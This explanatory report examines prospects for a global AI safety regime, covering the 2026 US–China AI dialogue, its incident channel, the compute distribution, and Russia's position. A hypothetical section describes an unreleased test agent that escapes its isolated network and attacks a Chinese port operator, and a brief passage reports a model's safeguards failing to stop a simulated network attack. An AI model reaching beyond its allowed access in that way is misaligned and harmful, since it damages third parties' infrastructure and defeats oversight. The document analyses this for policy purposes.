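# Feasibility of a global AI safety regime when Russia and other states are outside the US–China dialogue

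## What is a global AI safety regime, and why do talks start with two states?

AI safety means preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. A global AI safety regime would be the rules, institutions and habits through which states cooperate to do this. No such regime exists as of December 2026. One possible start is the dialogue on AI risk that the United States and China set up in 2026, which Washington calls the SI Dialogue ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred word for AI). Russia and most other states are not part of it.

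In international relations, the political scientist Stephen Krasner defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which governments' expectations converge in some area. A regime can include a treaty or a hotline that two militaries answer out of habit. "AI governance" is a broader term. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) uses it for all the policies, regulations and practices that steer how people develop and use AI, including domestic law. A country can therefore have strict AI laws without belonging to a regime.

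### Some terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers train one by adjusting a vast number of internal values (parameters, or weights) until the model performs well. This takes compute, meaning processing power, which analysts count in chips or arithmetic operations. The specialised chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so any figure for a country's share of the world's compute goes out of date quickly.

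A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two consequences that matter for any agreement between states: users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from a closed one, and nobody can recall the weights after release. An example from October 2026 involves browser security fixes, whose code browser makers often publish before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 apiece, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls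 managing this kind of misuse a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and cannot be undone.

Loss of control is a different danger, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. According to the same Singapore document, researchers worry about it now because AI companies have begun to hand major parts of their safety work and oversight to AI systems, and somebody has to establish that those systems are trustworthy.

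Finally, verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing. Much of the difficulty of AI agreements comes from this limitation.

### From weak to strong

Governments can build a regime from parts that differ greatly in what they require of a state. These parts appear below, roughly from least to most demanding.

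1. Shared principles. Governments declare in common what they regard as acceptable. Fifty-five states have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which, as Camp and Bachman summarise it, commits them to international law, accountability and human oversight.
2. Information exchange. Governments tell one another what they know about the risks and how they test for them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected Washington and Beijing to trade their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
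3. Incident reporting. A government warns others when something has gone wrong. The incident channel on which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 belongs here.
4. Common tests. Governments put models through the same examination and rely on the same result. An example is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation together examined a Chinese model.
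5. Limits on training or use. Governments forbid some kinds of development, or some applications. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses one proposal, Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under it the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040.
6. Inspection. Outsiders check whether a state is keeping to the limits. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do so at civil nuclear plants. For frontier AI the examples are still drafts, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would protect each leading power's own efforts to verify what everybody else is doing.
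7. Penalties. A state that breaks the rules, or stays outside them, pays for it. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test of 2006.

The order follows how much freedom and secrecy a government gives up. A state can endorse principles while giving up almost none of either. Incident reporting comes next, and it needs no inspectors, but its value depends on how candidly governments report their own accidents. Limits and the stronger commitments above them depend on verification, because a state that stops while a rival secretly carries on is worse off than if it had never signed.

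Common tests fit the order least well because they do not always need the consent of the state whose model is being tested. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their findings a week later. In their test, the model had to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The UK and the US learned this without needing a signed agreement from China. They could also test a publicly released Russian model without Russia's agreement, but not one that its owner kept private.

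### Why these two?

Both governments describe the United States and China as the main AI powers. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, President Trump said after his May 2026 visit to Beijing that other nations were in the race but that it was mostly between the two countries, Bessent spoke of "the two A.I. superpowers", and the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman called the countries two major AI powers. Governments have reasons to talk this way, so the figures need to be examined separately.

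The figures on models support the claim. Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. According to The Next Web (2026), American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice China's total for 2024. In the writer Dror Poleg's latest figures, from August 2026, the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

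The strongest public models are still American in late 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they run some months behind. How many months depends on who measures, and what:

- CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January.
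- In cyber skills, UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models released four months before it. Epoch AI in October placed its successor GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months back.

The estimates vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train toward a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for tasks a model has not seen before.

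Other measures make the gap look very small. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, had the best American model ahead by just 2.7% in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at around 3% in the autumn, as Cheng (2026) reports in *China narrowing AI gap with US*. These figures conflict with the others less than they seem to, because a lag of several months can amount to a small percentage. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found came to eight points on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, or about 5%. Months are the more useful unit for a safety regime because they measure how long it takes for a capability that only a few American companies possess to appear in a model that anyone can download, in Russia or anywhere else.

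Whether China could stay this close without help is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also conceded that the United States has no open-weight models that match China's on price and performance.

Compute is distributed far more unevenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put that total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. China is not about to catch up through its own factories. Epoch AI expects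 Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The Chinese figure is uncertain because smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling has supplied the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the big American owners.

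If the United States has 72% of compute and China 10%, the rest of the world has some 18%, nearly twice the Chinese share. By compute alone, one state leads and the others have much smaller shares. China belongs in the core because its developers use a modest share to build models close to the frontier, and they give many of them away. Neither country makes most of the hardware. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so a regime that covered only those who train the models would miss one of the places with the most leverage over them.

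### Capability and authority

Some Chinese scholars conclude from this concentration that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring other states to an effective framework. This argument appears in an essay on how the two countries could coexist, which the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published on May 13, 2026, the day Trump's visit to China began. The essay also warns that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in areas ranging from nuclear to financial. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of expert opinion that includes the essay, cautions that such views are not official policy.

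In the same survey, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects that global AI governance cannot be a closed club of a few technological powers and has to include the Global South. Treaty law supports this objection, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and having better models does not let a state bind others. The objection also fits the Chinese government's stated position. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and rules based on "broad consensus" rather than the wishes of a small group. Washington has not endorsed that approach.

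The two views are compatible if leading means drafting terms and then inviting other states to join. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes doing this with the 2024 US–China understanding that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, by extending it to Britain, France and Russia and into UN forums. But leading can also mean ruling over other states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement, begins with an executive council of only the United States and China. The council is expected to add states that have significant power or some hold over AI development, but to stay small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. That is a reasonable design choice, but it also creates the kind of club that Cai warns about.

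### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about "whether a US–China deal is feasible" often slide between three questions with different answers.

Whether the United States and China can agree depends on how each government sees its interests and how much it trusts the other. Trump has said that guardrails are hard to put in place between competitors, though he wanted some. Agreement becomes harder with each step from shared principles to penalties.

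The US and China could sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to reduce the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this might happen to a pause on frontier development. Each side still has an incentive to advance in secret. Between two equally capable countries, the pause holds only if the lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage exceeds some minimum length, because a shorter one would make cheating too tempting. Growing compute also makes the pause harder to sustain, and Plan A's pause would have to last five years. Even if both countries comply, a limit on their training does nothing about a model whose weights are already public, or about a third country that has gathered enough chips to train its own.

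Other states might reject a US–China agreement that worked perfectly because they had no part in writing it or because it kept them behind the US and China, and they might accept a useless one because it required nothing of them. Stanford HAI finds that more governments elsewhere are pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning that they are trying to build and keep their own national AI capacity. Meanwhile, the US and China are competing for other states' support. In August 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, described a draft American letter to dozens of countries. According to Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, the letter would shut these countries out of a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework.

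## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government announced these commitments in three sentences. In November the two presidents reportedly added "minimum guardrails", though it is unclear what these would be. None of these commitments is a treaty or limits what either country's developers may build.

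### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024, as President Biden and Xi Jinping had arranged in November 2023. Each delegation explained how its government approached the risks. The Americans also raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement. The governments spoke of a second round but did not hold one before Biden left office, although they reached an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024.

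Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit on May 14 and 15, 2026. During the summit, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). They also agreed to launch new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

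Planning for the talks took most of the summer. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* named Bessent as the expected American lead. The consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to an Associated Press story, *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the visit as more pomp than substance, but the visit produced the only AI commitments that both governments have put in writing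 this year.

Bessent presented the dialogue to an American audience on November 10, but accounts differ on how far it had progressed. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the Treasury's release of the speech, reports that the United States "has begun" the dialogue. Shi and Liu's Xinhua report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), states that the two countries were still establishing it.

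Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but this claim deserves some caution because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator. According to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Trump said only that the two leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules. Even that is a change of tone from September, when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

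Bessent said on November 20 that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The September texts

The White House published its account late on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese account a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI clauses of both.

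| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
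| Incidents | The two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The two countries agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The clauses are so similar that probably either one was based on the other or both came from a shared draft. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording specifies the month. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted an earlier one, presumably the talks in New York.

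The difference in name could matter more. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept to "AI" throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. On most definitions, no model now in use would qualify, so a channel for superintelligence incidents in that sense would cover nothing today. Trump plainly means AI in general, so the mismatch does no harm for now, but a later administration could read the words differently. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said the two presidents had discussed superintelligence with great interest in Shenzhen but had not gone into a definition.

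Taken literally, the texts commit each government to attend one more exchange of views and to help set up a channel. Delegations could satisfy the first commitment by reading out prepared positions, much as they did in Geneva. The texts set no schedule after November, and neither government promised to send anything through the channel.

### What is an incident, and who must report it?

The United States softened its language in the five days before the summit ended. Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism for incidents that could affect national security. The published texts provide for a communication channel and do not mention national security. A notification mechanism suggests that one government must warn the other, whereas a communication channel can exist without obliging either government to do anything. It is not public whether the Chinese side asked for the change.

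Bessent added some detail in his November speech. According to Newsroom America's summary, either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, which implies that the government of the country where a model was developed would do the reporting. But "promptly" could mean an hour or a week, and he did not say how much damage makes an incident serious. It is also unclear which country an open-weight model belongs to once someone in a third country has downloaded and altered it. His description of the channel does not bind China or the next treasury secretary. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

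Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", Berkowitz reports, and the comparison is useful because the Cold War line also began without a duty to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. Only in 1971 did they sign an agreement on nuclear accidents that answered the questions now open for AI:

- An incident was an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.
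- Each government had to notify the other of such an event immediately.
- The government whose weapon it was had to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.

So an empty channel can be a sensible beginning. But eight years is a very long time in AI.

### An escaped agent

A hypothetical case shows how much would have to happen outside the published texts. Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent, an AI system that can act on computers by itself, to see how well it finds software flaws. The test is supposed to run on an isolated network, but a configuration error lets the agent reach the internet on a Saturday. It breaks into the servers of a Chinese port operator and installs its attack tools on other hacked machines, some of them in Russia.

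The company has to notice the incident and then tell Washington. The September texts don't cover companies' obligations to their own governments, so reporting depends on American law and the company's candor. If its engineers spend two days working out what happened, Washington cannot send a warning during that time.

Once officials know about the event, they have to decide whether it counts as an incident under the agreement. They have no agreed criterion, and they have reasons to decide that it doesn't count. Sending an alert would mean admitting that an American system had attacked Chinese infrastructure and revealing something about a model that the company has not released. Using the channel is the step the two governments have agreed on. If officials decide to send an alert, they can do so provided that the channel is running and someone in Beijing is on duty to receive the message.

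Meanwhile the port operator has found the intrusion and traced it to the United States, so it looks to Chinese officials like an American cyberattack. They could use the channel to ask whether it was one, since "communication" is broad enough to cover questions, although Bessent spoke only of alerts. Asking would take little effort, and a quick, credible answer might prevent retaliation.

Chinese engineers would need technical evidence, such as the agent's logs and the flaws it exploited, to believe that the attack was an accident and to clean up after it. The texts do not require a government to provide this evidence. Intelligence agencies in both countries collect such flaws for their own use and might object to sharing them.

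The company can shut the agent down on its own servers, but the tools on the Russian machines keep running. The United States or China could contact Russia through ordinary diplomacy, but nothing in the SI Dialogue requires them to. Russia is not part of the incident channel, so it cannot use it to ask what is attacking its networks. The texts also do not provide for a later investigation, compensation, or a change in how companies run such tests.

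Deliberate attacks would be even harder to handle through the channel. Earlier in the summer, the Trump administration pressed the American developer Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. A government will not report its own hackers for misusing a model, so the channel is best suited to accidents and to crimes by groups that neither government controls.

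### Who would answer?

An official who cannot interpret a warning about an escaped AI agent can do little with it. This is the main argument for giving the work to agencies with technical capacity before expecting the channel to become a working process. These agencies could agree on an alert format and a severity scale, keep staff on duty, and rehearse with invented cases. They would also remain in place after a change of minister or a bad summit.

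The present arrangement falls some way short of that. Bessent and He are economic officials who also handle tariffs and farm purchases. The US government's expertise in testing models is largely in CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in 2025 as a network of research institutes and, unlike a regulator, cannot order a company to hand over its logs.

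Technical staff would not be enough, however, because they need permission to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. According to *Don't Blink*, a study of US–China communication by the think tank CSIS, Trump wants to deal with Xi directly, while Xi prefers envoys to settle matters before the leaders meet. Neither approach suits an emergency that unfolds over a weekend. The leaders would need to give duty officers standing permission to exchange technical facts without asking them first.

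### What each government wants

China has reason to share the American aim that Bessent described in May, keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors, because criminals with a capable model can attack Chinese banks as well as American ones. But a serious agreement would require more change from China, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while American companies mostly keep theirs closed. China would have to change its developers' business model and would probably want something in return.

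Washington also wants to stay ahead in AI. In May, Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance", and in June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). This restricts what American negotiators can offer. They can share methods for testing models more easily than they can accept a limit on training, because a limit might let China catch up.

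China treats AI as one part of a wider effort to make relations with Washington predictable. Its list of September outcomes puts a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" first and AI seventh of eight. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that the White House had already adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" in May. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* suggests that Chinese leaders may think time is on their side, in which case they would value steady relations more than a quick bargain.

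China also wants a say in the rules that other countries will follow. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Direct talks with the United States support this aim by confirming China's standing as one of two leading powers, but they fit poorly with its argument that all states should write the rules together.

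Each side has described the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. As long as asking for safety rules looks like an admission of falling behind, both governments have a reason to appear reluctant.

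The United States and China differ most openly on whether the rules should extend beyond them. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position is compatible with "minimum guardrails" between two states, but it is much harder to reconcile with using those guardrails as the starting point for a worldwide regime.

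### Are the talks worth having?

Chow reports that former US officials who favor the talks argue that they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. How much the talks add depends on what American agencies can already find out alone. The agencies can test published Chinese models without permission, as they did with Kimi K3. They cannot easily learn how unreleased models behave, what accidents Chinese companies have had, or which dangers Chinese officials take seriously. Governments closely guard information about unreleased models and accidents, so the talks are most likely to reveal what worries officials. That has some value, because an official who knows how the other side thinks about an escaped agent is less likely to mistake one for an attack.

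Exchanging test methods could do more. If Chinese developers test models better before publishing the weights, Americans and anyone else an attacker might target with those models are safer too. Sharing tests is risky because a good test for dangerous abilities also shows how to bring them out, but the two sides could begin with methods that reveal little.

The US–China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Developers in either country can still train and release any model they could have before September. On the published terms, sceptics are right that the dialogue does not reduce the dangers of building or releasing a model. The talks could plausibly reduce one other danger, that a government misreads an accident, but only if there is a channel with trained people at both ends.

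Modest evidence suggests that the talks can survive a dispute. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reports, and the presidents discussed AI anyway. In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But the AI dialogue has not yet required either government to make a major concession, so its durability is largely untested.

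George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press in September that the notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Any two governments could copy a well-designed alert form and agree to use it without a global agreement, but they have no form to copy yet. Russia belongs to APEC and the G20, but this has not given it a part in the talks that Trump and Xi hold alongside those forums.

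## Why is Russia outside, and what does its government want?

Russia has no seat in the SI Dialogue mainly because the United States and China set it up for just the two of them. The war in Ukraine better explains Russia's absence from the earlier Western-led AI summits. The Russian government does not appear to have asked for a seat. It wants states to write the rules at the United Nations and each state to control its own AI.

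### Possible reasons for Russia's absence

Andrei Sidorov, a Russian historian of international relations, gave the simplest explanation in September 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington. He told the state news service Vesti that the US and China invite nobody else to their dialogue because they lead in AI. *Историк отметил важность участия России в диалоге США и Китая* (Kazakov, 2026) reports that Sidorov regretted this and thought Russia should take part.

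The United States and China do lead Russia in AI. On Epoch AI's figures, all other countries share about 18% of the world's AI compute, and a Russian official claims only a place in the top ten. The country in tenth place can hold at most 2.25%, because the seven between it and China each hold at least as much. But this lead does not explain why Russia in particular is absent from the dialogue. Britain helped to test Kimi K3 and Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips, yet neither takes part, so Russia could improve its models a good deal and still not be invited.

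The war explains more about Russia's absence from the earlier summits. Britain appears not to have invited Russia to the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023; no invitation has come to light. Twenty-eight countries took part, including China and Ukraine. Kenya and Rwanda also attended, so Britain was not choosing guests by how close they were to the frontier of AI. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a British invitation would have been extraordinary.

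Russia also did not sign the statements that governments issued at the next two summits, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2025. It may still have been invited, since the United States and Britain attended the Paris summit and declined to sign. India, which has stayed on good terms with Moscow, hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and Russia reportedly endorsed the declaration. Whether Russia joined seems to have depended more on the host's relations with Moscow than on the quality of Russian models.

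The war is a weaker explanation for Russia's absence from the SI Dialogue, since Trump met Putin and Xi together in Shenzhen on November 19 while the fighting went on. Putin said afterwards that the three had discussed the opportunities and threats that AI creates, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026). But that conversation does not give Russian officials a place in the dialogue or on the incident channel, and American sanctions would rule out much technical work with Russian laboratories.

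The best-supported explanation for Russia's absence is that China and the United States prefer a two-sided dialogue. On September 28 a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Xinhua's *Китай рассчитывает поддерживать коммуникацию с США через межправительственный диалог по ИИ* (2026) reports his answer that the UN should remain the main channel and that the dialogue is an integral part of building stable relations between China and the United States. A third government has no obvious role in building those relations. Trump also opposes global rules. The preference for two sides explains why Britain, France, India and every other country are absent too, which the war does not.

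Russia is outside partly because of its own choices, starting with the decision to invade Ukraine. On AI, its officials have shown more interest in American investment than in joining the safety talks. When the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called contacts between the Chinese and American leaders "extremely important" on September 25, he was commenting on an extended trade truce, according to Life.ru's *Песков назвал чрезвычайно важными контакты Китая и США* (2026).

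Some prominent Russians doubt that the talks can achieve much. The state television presenter Dmitry Kiselyov called full cooperation between Washington and Beijing on AI utopian for now, arguing that AI is a weapon and that the two would never build a fighter jet together (Ilyukhin, 2026, *Киселёв оценил идею сотрудничества США и КНР в сфере искусственного интеллекта*). Neither Kiselyov nor Sidorov makes policy, but anyone who shares Kiselyov's view has little reason to want to join the talks.

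### The UN and sovereignty

The Foreign Policy Concept that Putin approved in March 2023 makes restoring the UN's central coordinating role a goal of Russian policy. In it, Russia objects to rules and standards that some states draw up without the equal participation of all those concerned. On October 1, 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum, Putin said the world needs to work out rules for AI use in good time (RIA Novosti, *Миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ, заявил Путин*, 2026). Russia therefore does not reject international AI rules as such, but it disputes who should write them.

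The UN suits Russia because its influence there does not depend on chips. Russia has one vote in the General Assembly, like every other member, and a veto in the Security Council. It has also started treaty negotiations at the UN despite American opposition. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed, and it adopted the finished text five years later. If an AI treaty took as long, developers would release several generations of models before it was adopted.

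Sovereignty has been part of Russian AI policy since at least 2019, when Putin approved a national AI strategy. The strategy lists "technological sovereignty" among its principles, meaning that Russia should have enough independence in AI, partly by favouring domestic technology. At a conference in Moscow on November 26, 2026, Putin proposed updating the strategy to run until 2036. He also said that Russia must itself set the requirements for the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems (RT, *Путин*, 2026).

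Putin gave two reasons for this, according to Kommersant's *Путин* (2026). The first is dependence on people abroad, who might "press a button" so that everything stops working, or secretly use a program for their own ends. He recalled how foreign partners "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position. The second reason is political. He argued that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of people and shapes how they think.

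The first worry is reasonable, and many governments that have no dispute with Washington share it. The second gives the state a reason to control what models tell Russians, which has little to do with preventing accidents. A Russian "safety requirement" could address either worry, so foreign negotiators would need to ask which one Moscow means.

Under this policy, Russia could most easily join the parts of a global regime that require it to give up little control, such as shared principles and incident reporting. It might accept common tests if Russian laboratories ran them. Foreign inspectors or limits set abroad would conflict directly with what Putin said in November. However, the United States and China guard their own control just as closely, and neither has agreed to inspection.

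There is some common ground. In the same speech, Putin called for human control over AI agents' actions and for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, though he opposed excessive bans. RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026) reports that he also mentioned "black October", specialists' name for October 2026, which refers to the growth in AI-assisted attacks. Russia therefore has a practical interest in the information shared through the US–China incident channel.

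In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He now argues that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and that people and autonomous systems have to work together, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). Russia does not have the newest models, so he has a reason to play down their importance. If he believes what he says, he would see little loss for Russia in accepting limits on frontier training, and little reason to offer anything in return for limits on others.

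### What officials claimed in the autumn

On October 12, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov criticised Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". American attempts "to replace generally accepted and clear terminology with this formulation are cause for concern", he said in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He called the change a departure from "human-centeredness", by which he meant keeping human control over significant decisions and using AI for the benefit of humanity. In his view, the change also fits an American strategy of technological dominance.

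The argument about the name is weak. Trump's stated reason for using a different name was that "artificial" makes the technology seem unreal, and renaming AI does not take any decision out of human hands. Alimov's other complaint is stronger. He said that technology and resources were becoming concentrated in "a narrow circle of states and corporations", that unilateral sanctions were becoming normal and that the digital divide was growing. The figures on compute support his point about concentration, though China is part of that circle and Alimov aimed his criticism at the United States.

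On October 28 another Foreign Ministry official, Andrei Akulchev, said at the Russia–Africa summit in Moscow that Russia has considerable staff, scientific and technical capacity and energy for AI, and is ready to share it "honestly, on equal terms, without political conditions". Akulchev is the acting head of the ministry's department of international information security. The headline of RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026) describes this as an offer of AI technology, but Akulchev spoke of Russia's "potential", and the article mentions no system, recipient, price or date.

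He clearly made the offer, but whether Russia could deliver much is less certain. Akulchev said that Russia ranks in the top ten for total computing power and infrastructure readiness, and that AI adoption in priority sectors has passed 30%, but the report gives no source for either figure. The offer still makes sense as diplomacy, because African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, where Russia wants AI rules made. The phrase "without political conditions" also sets Russia apart from the United States, whose draft letter in August would have made countries choose between the American and Chinese camps.

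The boldest claims come from Kirill Dmitriev, who heads a state fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, and is Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation. On November 27 he said that Russia sees interest from the United States, China and other countries in joint AI projects, and that it has a powerful competitive advantage in energy for AI. Rutkovskaya's *Дмитриев* (2026) names no project and quotes no American or Chinese official. Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026) reports the same claim, but Dmitriev is again the only source.

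Dmitriev had been making similar claims for months:

- In June he said that AI cooperation between Russia and the United States could begin in a year (Interfax, *Сотрудничество РФ и США в сфере ИИ может начаться через год*, 2026).
- On October 21 he said that talks on joint data centres were already under way (Life.ru, *Россия и США обсуждают создание совместных дата-центров для ИИ, сообщил Дмитриев*, 2026).
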